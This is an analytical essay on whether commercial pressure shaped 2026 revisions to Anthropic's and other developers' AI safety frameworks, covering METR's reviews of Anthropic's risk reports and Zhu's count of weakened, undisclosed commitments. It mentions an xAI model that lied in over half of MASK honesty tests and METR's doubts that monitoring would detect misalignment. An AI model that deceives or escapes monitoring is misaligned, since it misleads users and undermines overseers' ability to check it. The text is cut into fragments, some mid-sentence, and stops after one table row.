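In February 2026, the US Defense Department gave Anthropic a much shorter deadline, after months of negotiations over military use of the company's Claude models. On Tuesday 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until 5:01 p.m. on Friday to loosen its restrictions (Fortune, 2026). According to a CNN report carried by KRDO NewsChannel 13, Anthropic risked losing a $200 million contract and was also threatened with what was effectively a government blacklist. Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which the government had used during the COVID-19 pandemic to expand production of medical supplies.

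Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on the same Tuesday, according to Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*. CNN's story gives inconsistent dates for the ultimatum, Tuesday in one paragraph and the day before the policy change in another.

Gizmodo's *Anthropic Rolls Back Safety Protocols* also reported Anthropic's statement that the change was unrelated to the negotiations. The statement is weak evidence by itself, because the company would probably have denied a connection either way, but other evidence supports it.

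The dispute was over Anthropic's refusal to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Dropping the commitment to pause did not meet any of the Pentagon's demands.

Some of the work behind version 3.0 also predates the ultimatum. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) quotes one safety goal as the company set it on 19 February, five days earlier. The ultimatum is therefore unlikely to have prompted the new policy, although the earlier months of negotiation could have influenced it.

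Anthropic then refused the Pentagon's terms. On 27 February, President Trump announced that the government would cancel the contract, and Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk (Center for AI Safety, *AI Safety Newsletter #69*). Anthropic's refusal in the same week that it rewrote its safety policy makes it less likely that the rewrite was meant to placate the Pentagon.

The dispute may have mattered indirectly, because a company that expects to lose government work depends more on its other customers, and a pause in training could drive them away too. Constantin (2026), in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*, reported that 90% of the Pentagon's classified AI work had left Anthropic by September. If executives foresaw this in February, they had another reason to remove a promise that could halt training, but no public evidence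 shows that they reasoned this way.

Federal customers can also weaken the legal force of a safety framework. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. Suppose a company's framework requires a certain safeguard on every model it deploys, but a federal contract requires a version without it. The company might then face no penalty under California law for supplying that version, even though doing so would break its own policy.

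### The February funding round

Anthropic announced on 12 February 2026 that it had raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. Twelve days later, it released version 3.0 of its safety policy. Investors had reason to dislike the old policy, because it contained a promise that could have stopped training for years and threatened the growth they were paying for.

If investors had insisted that Anthropic drop the commitment, one might expect the change to come before they invested. But they could have accepted a private assurance instead, so the order of events is only weak evidence against their influence. The round also raised Anthropic's valuation, which meant that a pause could destroy more value, but the $30 billion in new funding would have helped the company survive one. An investor's written request to drop the commitment, or a board paper that listed it as an obstacle to raising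 money, would be stronger evidence of investor influence.

The coincidences with the ultimatum and the funding round are also less striking than they look, because a company of Anthropic's size is often near a commercially important date. Suppose it has six funding rounds, major launches or large contract disputes a year, and an observer suspects any revision made up to two weeks before or after one. If these periods do not overlap, they cover 174 days of the year, so a revision on a randomly chosen day would have a 48% chance of looking suspicious.

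## How pressure can shape what a developer learns

Commercial pressure can affect what a developer learns as well as what it decides. In motivated reasoning, people look for and weigh evidence in a way that favours the conclusion they want, usually without noticing. Staff who reason this way may revise a safety policy because of a sincere belief that they would not have formed with less at stake.

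When pressure shapes what a developer learns, the causal model has an added arrow from stakes (S) to information (I). The term kS represents this arrow in I = aE + kS + u, where k measures how strongly higher stakes shift the reading of evidence towards a weaker clause.

Suppose a company never weakens a clause just to save money, so that d = 0 and revisions depend on information alone (R = cI + w). Each extra unit of stakes still weakens the clause by ck, because it changes what the staff believe. With c = 0.8 and k = 0.5, that is 0.4, the same as in a company with unbiased staff and a direct response to money of d = 0.4. An analyst with a perfect record of the staff's beliefs would miss this effect. She would find that beliefs explained the revisions and stakes explained nothing further, and would wrongly conclude that pressure played no part.

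Sincere testimony and careful internal memos therefore can't rule out pressure. The donor's offer to cover the company's losses would show whether money mattered only if it came before anyone planned the tests. If it came the day before the board voted, the staff would already believe that the clause was unnecessary and would drop it anyway.

### Where the bias can enter

Managers influence what a company learns when they decide which tests to fund. A company that fears bad news might spend heavily on testing its jailbreak defences, which it can repair if they fail, and little on a laboratory trial that could show its model is dangerous. Every result would be accurate, but few could have counted against a launch. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial in biology, which is evidence against this kind of avoidance.

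Staff also have to interpret unclear results, and a small bias in each interpretation can add up. Suppose ten results are equally likely whether a model is safe or dangerous, but staff read each as favouring safety by 1.2 to 1. Together they favour safety by about 6 to 1, which turns even odds into an 86% probability that the model is safe. Each misreading shifts the evidence by only 0.8 decibels, less than the smallest change in belief that I. J. Good thought people could reliably judge, so a reviewer who checked the readings one at a time might not object to any of them.

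When a team stops testing also affects what it learns. Suppose a test wrongly clears a dangerous model 20% of the time. If the team accepts the first reassuring result but looks for faults after each alarming one and reruns the test, up to four runs in total, it will clear the model 59% of the time (1 − 0.8⁴, if the runs are independent). This happens even if the team finds a real fault before each rerun, because it never looks for faults in the reassuring result. Outsiders can correct for this only if the company publishes every run.

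### The bargaining experiments

Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, tested whether the point at which people learn which side they are on makes a difference. They gave pairs of students the file of a Texas lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. One student played the plaintiff and the other the defendant. Each student privately guessed how much a judge who had read the same file had awarded, with a cash bonus for accuracy. The pair then had half an hour to agree on a settlement for real money, and their legal costs rose as they talked. If they failed to agree, the judge's award decided the payment.

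| When the students learned their side | Pairs | Average gap between the two sides' guesses | Pairs that failed to settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reading the file | 47 | $18,555 | 28% |
| After reading the file | 47 | $6,936 | 6% |

Only accuracy earned the bonus, so the students had no reason to exaggerate their guesses. Those who knew their side from the start seem to have read the file differently. When students learned their side later, the gap shrank by 63%, and the remaining gap could have been due to chance (standard error about $4,200).

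In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997), Babcock and Loewenstein report that telling people about the bias beforehand did not reduce it, because they expected it in their opponents and not in themselves. In *Creating Convergence* (1997), Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff reduced it by having students list the weaknesses of their own case before bargaining. The gap was $4,676 for these students and $21,783 for students who made no list, and failures to settle fell from 35% to 4%.

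Staff who assess a model at an AI company are in the same position as the students who knew their side before they read the case file. Before they see any results, they know when the launch is due, and many own shares in the company. The experiments don't show how large the effect would be at a company, though. The students spent an afternoon on a stranger's lawsuit, while safety staff are experts who may care more about avoiding a catastrophe than about the share price. The experiments also measured the gap between two opposing sides, and a company assessing its own model has no opponent reviewing the same evidence.

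The result suggests that a company should decide how it will read the evidence before it knows how that evidence will affect its business. A company does this when it writes a capability threshold years before any model comes close to it. If the company rewrites the threshold as its models approach it, it loses that protection, even if the new wording is better. Anthropic last redefined its threshold for AI-accelerated research on 8 July 2026, and its next risk report assessed the models it had on 15 July.

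The drawback of writing definitions early is that the people writing them know less. A company that has to rewrite a definition late could keep some of the protection an early definition gives by having evaluators score results without knowing which model produced them.

### Karnofsky on declaring a threshold crossed

Holden Karnofsky describes pressure of this kind inside Anthropic before version 3.0. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to pause or slow down unilaterally if it found that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, for state-level weapons or for AI research. Staff knew that this could badly damage the company, and Karnofsky saw little public benefit in it. He felt enormous pressure to declare that the models lacked the relevant capabilities and that the safeguards were on track to be strong enough. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls as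 a result.

Karnofsky's account of the pressure is fairly strong evidence that it existed, since an employee has little to gain from inventing it. He did have some reason to report it, though, because it was one of his arguments for a change he had spent a year promoting. His view that no unreasonable call resulted is much weaker evidence. Someone whose judgement the pressure had distorted would probably say the same, and Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Even if he is right, ten readings that each lean slightly towards a finding of safety could all be reasonable and still produce the wrong answer.

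Karnofsky infers that developers assess risk more honestly when a finding of danger has milder consequences for them. Under version 3.0, Anthropic doesn't have to argue in its Risk Reports that it has met a standard it must meet to continue. A finding of danger therefore has milder consequences than before, which in the model makes S smaller and reduces the bias kS.

The reply is that a company which loses less by admitting a danger also has less reason to act on it. Which policy works better depends on how often staff recognise a danger and how often the company then acts. In an invented example, staff under a strict policy recognise a dangerous model 40% of the time, and the company then always pauses. Under a mild policy they recognise it 90% of the time, but the company takes adequate action after only 30% of those findings. The strict policy therefore leads to adequate action in 40%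 of cases and the mild one in 27%. The mild policy would do better only if the company acted adequately on more than 44% of its findings.

Karnofsky would reject the assumption that the company always pauses. He doesn't believe such a policy would make any frontier developer pause for long. If the company in the example would honour its promise only half the time, the strict policy leads to action in 20% of cases, and the mild one does better. The case for milder consequences is therefore strongest if the old promise was never credible, but that is awkward for the company that made the promise to argue.

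He also thinks staff will still act under the new policy, because missing a public goal would embarrass the company, annoy its leaders and count against people in performance reviews. He accepts that this is a weaker incentive than a halt to training.

Anthropic's second Risk Report, published in August 2026, offers a first test. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating for misalignment, the danger that a model pursues harmful goals of its own, from "very low" to "low". It also raised its rating for known chemical and biological weapons after disclosing that a gap in its classifiers had gone unnoticed for eleven months. Karnofsky's inference predicts this candour. But the models had also become more capable, and no rating rose above "low", so the company has yet to show that it would report an embarrassingly high risk.

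A company can also list weaknesses in its argument without letting them affect its conclusions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section on the limitations of its misalignment argument and a review of that argument by Claude. Yet Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, complains that Anthropic several times concedes versions of his objections and then carries on as if it hadn't. The exercise was useful for the students who listed weaknesses because they then changed their estimates.

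### Comparing Anthropic's reading with METR's

An outside reviewer with less at stake can supply the missing comparison. Let the developer's reading of the evidence be aE + kS + u, as before, and let the reviewer's be aE + u′, where u′ is whatever else influences the reviewer. The gap between them is:

kS + (u − u′)

If both have the same data and use the same methods, u and u′ are equal and the gap measures the bias. Otherwise the gap also reflects differences in data and method.

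METR reviewed parts of both of Anthropic's 2026 risk reports. In May, METR (2026) examined the February report's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. It agreed with the conclusion but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate, and would probably have disagreed based on the original report alone. It was persuaded by evidence from after the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated research in a key domain.

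Much of METR's criticism concerned a survey of Anthropic's staff. The sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", which made the model look less capable. That mistake is only weak evidence of bias. An unbiased person's mistakes favor the convenient answer about half the time, so even if a biased person's always did, one such mistake would at most double the odds of bias. Stronger evidence is that Anthropic accepted a weak survey on a question where a different answer would have been costly, though a team short of time might have done the same.

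In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's view of the August report's argument about misalignment. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic said, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They did not think the safeguards or the alignment training justified much confidence, and they doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. A conclusion that depends on limited abilities stops being valid as the models improve.

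Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Examples missing from the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and they changed none of their conclusions while Anthropic checked the review.

### The estimate just below two

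METR's November work, for which it took no payment, was much more thorough. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, studied internal data and held about fifteen interviews.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early-warning threshold for AI-accelerated research, a doubling of the pace of progress, and that the August report had understated the acceleration.

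Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the wording of the two versions of the August report. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but said it had not reached a doubling. In the private version, it put its central estimate just below a factor of two and thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

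Anthropic's public sentence was defensible, but readers could not tell from it how close the company was to its own threshold. Crossing that threshold brings new obligations, and near it even a tiny bias can change the answer. A 2% bias is enough to move an estimate from 2.01 to 1.97.

The private wording is also some evidence against motivated reasoning, because the people who wrote it had evidently taken the inconvenient possibility seriously. The public version left out that uncertainty. Commercial pressure may have affected what Anthropic disclosed without much changing what it believed, or Anthropic may just have wanted to keep exact figures from competitors.

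A company's interests do not always favour a low estimate of how much AI speeds up research. Faster research may appeal to investors, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. According to Ajeya Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the company wrote in its November filing for the sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. An analyst who assumes that commercial pressure always pushes towards reassurance could mistake a claim meant to impress investors for a reluctant admission of risk.

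### Other reasons for the gap

METR and Anthropic could have reached different answers without any bias. METR had data up to late October, while the August report covered models from July. The choice of models also matters. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once and then returned to its old pace. Including Anthropic's unreleased models makes that argument hard to maintain.

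The result also depends on the method. METR's main estimate used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. By that measure, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Bot Mutiny reports that the ratio fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that this might be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

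The baselines also differ. METR compared recent progress with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, but Anthropic's threshold refers to the fastest sustained rate. If that rate was 15% above the average, progress at 1.9 times the average would be only 1.65 times the fastest rate, well short of the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version, still concluded from the published findings that Anthropic had already crossed it. She treats the doubling METR found as enough to satisfy the definition.

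People outside the company had also underestimated the acceleration. Mowshowitz notes that METR's own team had not expected it to be substantial, and that Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. These researchers had no product to protect, so if they made the same mistake, Anthropic's low estimate is weak evidence that commercial interests caused its error.

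Readers cannot settle the matter from the published evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. The redactions cover METR's analysis of what might slow further acceleration and, according to Cotra, METR's reasons for thinking that AI now causes most of the speed-up. METR could share its main conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence it had left out. It also warned that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so another reviewer might have read it differently.

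Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to speed up. Keeping such details secret may well be good for safety, but it also protects the company's lead, so safety and commercial advantage are both possible motives for the redactions, as they are for the policy revisions.

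The comparison also depends on METR's independence. If the reviewer has its own bias k′ in the same direction, the gap is only (k − k′)S, and the developer looks more objective than it is. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic to check it. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges adds that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it gives METR. This gives METR a reason to be gentle if it wants to be invited back.

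METR's conduct since Gyges published that criticism in September counts against its strongest version. METR reported that Anthropic may have crossed a threshold without saying so, and publicised how much evidence the company had withheld. A reviewer eager to please would probably have done neither. In all three reviews, METR found the evidence less reassuring than Anthropic did. If reviewers were equally likely to err in either direction, this would happen by chance one time in eight. But reviewers look for weaknesses, so an unbiased developer would often get three critical reviews too. A better test would track the gap between METR's and Anthropic's assessments over many reviews, with the same data and methods each time, and see whether it widens when Anthropic has more to lose.

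## What the direction and disclosure of changes reveal

Few outsiders will ever have METR's access to a developer's data, but anyone can compare an old safety framework with the new one to see whether each commitment became stronger or weaker, then check how much of this the developer disclosed in its changelog or announcement. Critics often see it as a sign of commercial pressure when most changes weaken commitments or when changes go undisclosed. They expect honest learning to tighten rules about as often as it loosens them, and a company with a good reason for a change to mention it. Zhu measured both patterns across the industry.

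### How Zhu counted the changes

The September 2026 study draws on 43 framework documents and any explanations the developers published for their revisions. Zhu traced twelve of the nineteen revisions clause by clause. The other seven include all five for which Anthropic published a redline, a marked-up copy showing every edit. The count therefore leaves out two disputed changes, the insider exemption of May 2025 and the reworded biological threshold of May 2026.

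Zhu studied 710 commitments, counting any statement in which a developer commits itself to a practice, whether the wording is as strong as "must" or as weak as "may". Zhu compared each commitment in an older version of a policy with the newer version and recorded whether it had stayed the same, become stronger, become weaker, disappeared, or moved to a companion document or a list of non-binding recommendations. Commitments that appeared only in the newer version counted as additions.

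A change was material if it altered the commitment's scope, trigger or strength, who had to act, what the developer would disclose, or what followed from a test result. Rewording at the same strength did not count. If a commitment became stricter in one respect and looser in another, Zhu recorded a weakening.

Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the developer's account of the revision would learn that this commitment had changed in this direction. Some accounts answered half the question. Microsoft, for example, lengthened the interval between reviews of its framework from six months to twelve and wrote that it was "adjusting the update cadence". Zhu calls such changes partially announced, and calls a change silent if the account does not even mention the kind of commitment involved. Leaving out xAI, which published no accounts, there were 392 material changes, of which 118 were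 silent and 134 partially announced. The strict rate counts both groups as unidentified, and the lenient rate counts only the first:

strict rate = (118 + 134) / 392 = 64%

lenient rate = 118 / 392 = 30%

Language models did much of the coding. A Claude model first coded all 710 commitments. Zhu judged 244 of the results individually and accepted the other 466 after checking 45 of them and changing one. The same model then coded all the commitments three more times, and Zhu re-examined the 249 on which any of these runs disagreed with the earlier codes. Fresh copies of the model coded those 249 again without seeing the answers, and two other Claude models each coded a sample of fifty. No other person coded anything independently, and Zhu had written the rules and knew the hypothesis. All the models came from Anthropic, one of the companies under study, although version 3.0 of its policy still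 had one of the highest shares of weakenings.

These checks support the findings on direction better than those on disclosure. Zhu measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The two other models scored 0.92 against Zhu's codes on whether a commitment had become stronger or weaker, but only 0.59 and 0.60 on whether the developer had announced the change. Researchers usually require at least 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. Most of the disagreements about announcements were over whether they were full or partial. Zhu's re-examination and the review that followed also cut the lenient rate from 53% to 30%, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%.

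### Most changed commitments became weaker

Zhu classified 230 of the 306 material changes to existing commitments (75%) as weakenings, a category that includes removals and moves out of the binding text. The share stays between 67% and 78% when any one developer is left out. Zhu also counted mixed changes, which affected 54 commitments, as weakenings. If all 54 were counted as strengthenings instead, weakenings would still make up 58%.

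Three of the twelve revisions strengthened more commitments than they weakened. Google DeepMind's version 3.1 strengthened ten and weakened six, Meta's revision of April 2026 strengthened thirteen and weakened eleven, and xAI's revision of December 2025 strengthened three and weakened one.

The 75% also leaves out 173 new commitments. With these included, weakenings make up 230 of the 479 changes, or 48%. Neither percentage shows whether the frameworks became weaker overall, because both count a promise to publish a report the same as a promise to stop training. A third of the additions come from Meta's revision. Zhu warns that the figure for Naver, a South Korean company, is too high because its first framework survives in English only as a summary page.

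Stelling and colleagues compared the wording of two revisions. In its February 2025 draft framework, xAI committed to having outside experts try to defeat its safeguards. In the August version, it said only that it "may" give such experts unredacted versions of its publications. xAI also changed a promise to notify law enforcement immediately about certain incidents into something it "may" do.

In version 2.0 of its safety policy, Google DeepMind said it would update its safety cases, the written arguments that a model's risks are acceptable, as it tested safeguards and revised its threat models. In version 3.0, it said it may update them if it considers this necessary. Version 3.0 also merged two cyber thresholds into one, replaced the names of three oversight councils with "appropriate governance function", and allowed the company to consider marginal risk in deployment decisions.

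Learning could explain some of these edits. For example, staff might have found they could not tell the two cyber thresholds apart in practice. It is harder to think of a discovery about risk that would lead a company to stop naming its oversight bodies, though an internal reorganisation might.

All the changes that Stelling and colleagues list lowered the companies' scores, so their comparison makes the revisions look more one-sided than they were. Zhu found seventeen weakenings in each of the same two revisions, along with ten strengthenings at xAI and seven at Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues also point out that a company might simplify its public text while improving what it does internally.

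### Why honest learning could produce mostly weakenings

Developers probably notice rules that are too strict more easily than rules that are too lax, because a strict rule causes trouble every week while a lax one may cause none until there is an accident. Learning alone could therefore produce more weakenings than strengthenings, so the observed 75% share of weakenings does not by itself show commercial pressure. If developers made both kinds of mistake equally often and found them equally easily, learning would produce about 50% weakenings, and 75% would look like evidence of pressure.

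In a hypothetical example, 100 commitments are flawed, half too strict and half too lax. Developers notice 60% of the overly strict ones, because those cause them problems, and 20% of the overly lax ones. They fix every flaw they notice and change nothing else.

| Invented figures | Too strict | Too lax |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed commitments | 50 | 50 |
| Share the developer notices | 60% | 20% |
| Corrections | 30 weakenings | 10 strengthenings |
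| Flaws that remain | 20 | 40 |

Of the 40 changes, 30 (75%) are weakenings, and every one of them corrects a real error. But most of the remaining flaws are rules that are too lax, so a developer can make only justified changes and still end up with a policy that leans towards too little caution.

Research on organisations gives some reason to expect this. Levitt and March (1988) write in *Organizational Learning* that an organisation becomes more likely to use a routine it associates with meeting a target, and less likely to use one it associates with missing a target. A strict safety rule that delays a launch is immediately linked to a missed target, while a lax rule can look like a success for years. *Sailing Too Close to the Wind?*, a paper on patient safety, describes how staff come to treat poor practice as normal when no harm follows.

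In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Karnofsky, an Anthropic insider, writes that the old policy had been distorting the company's safety work "on a daily basis". He says he would have pushed for a much less ambitious first version had he known how hard the policy would be to change. He thinks people should judge a revision on its merits without presuming that loosening is bad.

Karnofsky's account also suggests another way learning could make 75% of changes weakenings. The first frameworks may have been too strict. If 75 of the 100 flawed commitments were too strict and developers noticed 40% of each kind, they would again make 30 weakenings and 10 strengthenings, but this time 45 of the 60 remaining flawed commitments would be too strict. Outsiders could therefore test this by examining the clauses that have survived several revisions. If most of these are still too strict, developers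 have probably been correcting overambitious drafts. If most are too lax, either uneven attention or pressure could explain it.

Stelling and colleagues gave the frameworks low scores, which suggest that the frameworks are lax. But someone who thinks standards from other high-risk industries are too demanding for AI would not accept those scores as evidence.

How strongly a weakening favours pressure over learning depends on how common weakenings would be under each. Suppose 90% of changes would be weakenings under pressure and 50% under learning. Each weakening would then favour pressure by 1.8 to 1. If uneven attention raises the figure for learning to 75%, the ratio falls to 1.2 to 1, which is less than one decibel. With that higher figure, each strengthening would favour learning by 2.5 to 1. An analyst cannot multiply these ratios across all 306 changes, because the changes come from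 only twelve revisions.

### Pressure can decide which mistakes get noticed

Uneven attention to strict and lax rules can reflect commercial pressure, because strict rules cause developers problems partly by costing them money. Executives hear about a delayed launch from the sales team and customers, but a threshold set too high mainly endangers people outside the company, who are not present when it makes decisions.

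Suppose the developer in the example would notice only 30% of its overly strict rules, instead of 60%, if those rules didn't cost it money. It would then make 15 weakenings and 10 strengthenings, so 60% of its changes would be weakenings. The other 15 weakenings in the example happen only because the rules cost money. Each still fixes a real flaw, and the staff could write an honest memo justifying it without mentioning revenue. Unlike in motivated reasoning, the staff read the evidence correctly, but they look mainly for flaws that cost the developer money.

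Some of the trouble that strict rules cause isn't commercial. Karnofsky says the people who carry out such policies are often the most concerned about safety, and that badly chosen rules can keep them from more important work. They would notice those rules even if the company lost no money. No one has measured how much of the attention is due to commercial losses and how much to this interference with other work, so the 30% in the example is only a guess.

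A serious accident can shift attention to rules that are too lax. According to UT News' *Study examines why organizations repeat big mistakes* (2016), drug companies that had made a serious error filed far fewer patent applications and did more drug testing, but their caution faded with time. If AI developers behave similarly, they can be expected to tighten their frameworks after an incident and later drift back towards loosening them. To avoid this drift, a developer could pay a team to look for rules that are too lax before anything goes wrong. If it did so and still mostly weakened its rules, uneven attention would be a less convincing explanation for the changes.

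The weakening share fell from 78% in revisions made before 2026 to 72% in those made since. If growing revenue were pushing developers to weaken more of what they change, we would expect it to rise. But the two periods involve partly different companies, and a developer's later revisions start from a text it has already weakened.

### What developers leave out of their accounts

On the strict reading, developers failed to identify 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. The table gives the figures for each revision with a published account.

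| Revision | Weakenings not fully identified | Strengthenings not fully identified |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 21 of 47 | 6 of 10 |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 43 of 56 | 3 of 4 |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 19 of 30 | 1 of 2 |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 of 17 | 4 of 7 |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 10 |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 6 of 11 | 6 of 13 |
| Microsoft, 1 to February 2026 | 8 of 9 | 3 of 4 |
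| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 10 of 11 | 3 of 4 |
| All eight | 130 of 187 (70%) | 28 of 54 (52%) |

Zhu reports that a gap this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time (p = 0.022), but that test treats every change as independent. Weakenings were less visible than strengthenings in seven of the eight revisions, all but Anthropic's first. If direction made no difference, this would happen in seven or more revisions about 4% of the time. But several of these comparisons depend on very few strengthenings. If Zhu had coded one more strengthening in Anthropic's version 3.0 as unidentified, the count would fall to six, and a count of six or more would occur by chance about 14% of the time.

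The gap also nearly vanishes on the lenient reading, under which developers said nothing about 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings (p = 0.74). The difference comes from partial announcements, which mention the kind of commitment but not how it changed. When Google DeepMind removed a numerical example, a doubling, from its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, it announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions. The coders also disagreed most about this category, so the finding about direction depends on the least reliable part of the coding.

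Long explanations did not make the changes much easier to find. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 of its policy runs to more than 14,000 words and explains at length why the company gave up unilateral commitments, but it fully identifies only 28 of 86 material changes. It never mentions that the company removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Accounts with more separate items tended to identify a larger share of changes, but eight revisions are too few to establish the pattern. Redlines are the clearest accounts. For version 3.1, the redline marked all five material changes, while the written summaries failed to identify two of them on the strict reading.

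Disclosure did not clearly improve after SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The strict rate was 60% for the three earlier revisions and 67% for the five later ones. Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind appear in both groups. Anthropic's rate rose from 56% to 67%, while Google DeepMind's fell from 75% to 48%. These figures can't show what effect the law had. It requires developers to justify material changes, but not to list them one by one.

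### Blind spots and selective presentation

Zhu considers two explanations from sociology for the missing changes. The first, from Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger space shuttle disaster, is structural secrecy. In a large organisation, each specialist sees only their own part of the work, so nobody sees every change. Whoever writes the changelog describes the revision as its planners understood it and misses many individual edits. However, this gives no reason to expect changelogs to omit weakenings more often than strengthenings.

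The second is decoupling, in which an organisation keeps the formal structure it shows outsiders separate from what it does. Such an organisation would advertise its new safeguards and say less about those it had loosened. Zhu thinks the gap between weakenings and strengthenings fits decoupling better, but draws no conclusion about motive and notes that the people who write changelogs may just be enthusiastic about the new measures.

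Even if a company deliberately left some changes out of its account, the omissions would not show why it made those changes. A developer that loosened a rule on good evidence might still not mention it, since critics tend to treat any loosening as a retreat. Karnofsky complains that people in this field have some reason to fear admitting mistakes. Suppose a developer that had learned something would omit a weakening from its account 65% of the time, and one under pressure would do so 75% of the time. Finding an omission would then raise the probability of pressure only from 50% to 54%.

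Several developers openly disclosed their largest self-serving changes, which a company trying to hide such changes would presumably conceal first. OpenAI's changelog listed its escape clause for rivals' unsafe releases, but omitted the replacement of a promise to keep enabling outside research and government access with a discretionary clause about third-party evaluation. Meta stated that its policy for models crossing its "high" risk threshold had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". But Zhu found nothing in Anthropic's first changelog about the loss of a general promise to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its safety procedures fell behind. Under the new text, the company would instead "act promptly to reduce interim risk".

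The rates for different kinds of commitment also fit blind spots fairly well. Developers failed to identify 78% of changes to governance, such as who reviews what, but only 53% of changes to what must happen after a worrying test result. Commitments of the second kind are more likely to delay a launch, so a company hiding the weakening of costly commitments should have disclosed those changes least often. Zhu did not test these differences, though, and companies may announce such changes because they expect outsiders to spot them anyway.

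An unexplained change can also have an innocent reason. GovAI notes that Anthropic dropped radiological and nuclear risks from version 3.0 of its policy without explaining why, and suggests that the company may have decided they were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. If that was the reason, Anthropic could have explained it in a sentence or two.

Other observers are more willing to infer commercial pressure. Gallagher wrote *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* for the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks edits to AI companies' policies. In her view, commitments consistently give way when they conflict with releasing a model, and she blames a system that lets companies write and judge their own rules. Her examples are commitments that gave way, so they cannot show how often others held. But she connects particular rules with particular launches, which a count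 of weakened rules does not do.

In one of her cases, xAI's framework of August 2025 barred the company from deploying a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%, arguing that the limit did not apply to it. A later model scored 49%, just inside the limit. According to Zhu's data, the framework still contained the limit in December 2025, along with a plan to add others based on different tests. By June 2026, xAI had replaced the limit with general criteria with no number, and it published no explanation.

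xAI removed a limit that one of its models had exceeded and another had nearly reached, which is stronger evidence of pressure than the direction of a change or silence about it alone. The company may have learned that the test was a poor guide to how its models behave in use, but then one would expect it to choose a better test or at least say what was wrong with the old one.

Zhu recommends that the law require developers to list every material change and its direction. A company could still give a self-serving reason for each entry, but it could no longer explain dozens of changes with one general statement. Outsiders would also know which changes to ask about.

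## Separating information from stakes by timing

A full list of changes would not show why a developer made them, but their dates can help, because new information and higher stakes do not always arrive together. A revision shortly before a launch, which critics usually look for, is weak evidence of commercial pressure, because launches are frequent and preparing for one also teaches staff about the policy.

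### Revisions and launches

The table pairs each of Anthropic's revisions with the company's next major launch, meaning the general release of its most capable generally available model to date. This definition excludes Mythos Preview, which went only to selected organisations on 7 April 2026. Opus 4.7 came out nine days later and was less capable than Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026).

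| Version | Date | Direction of the changes | Next major launch | Days until launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Mostly weaker | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 22 October 2024 | 7 |
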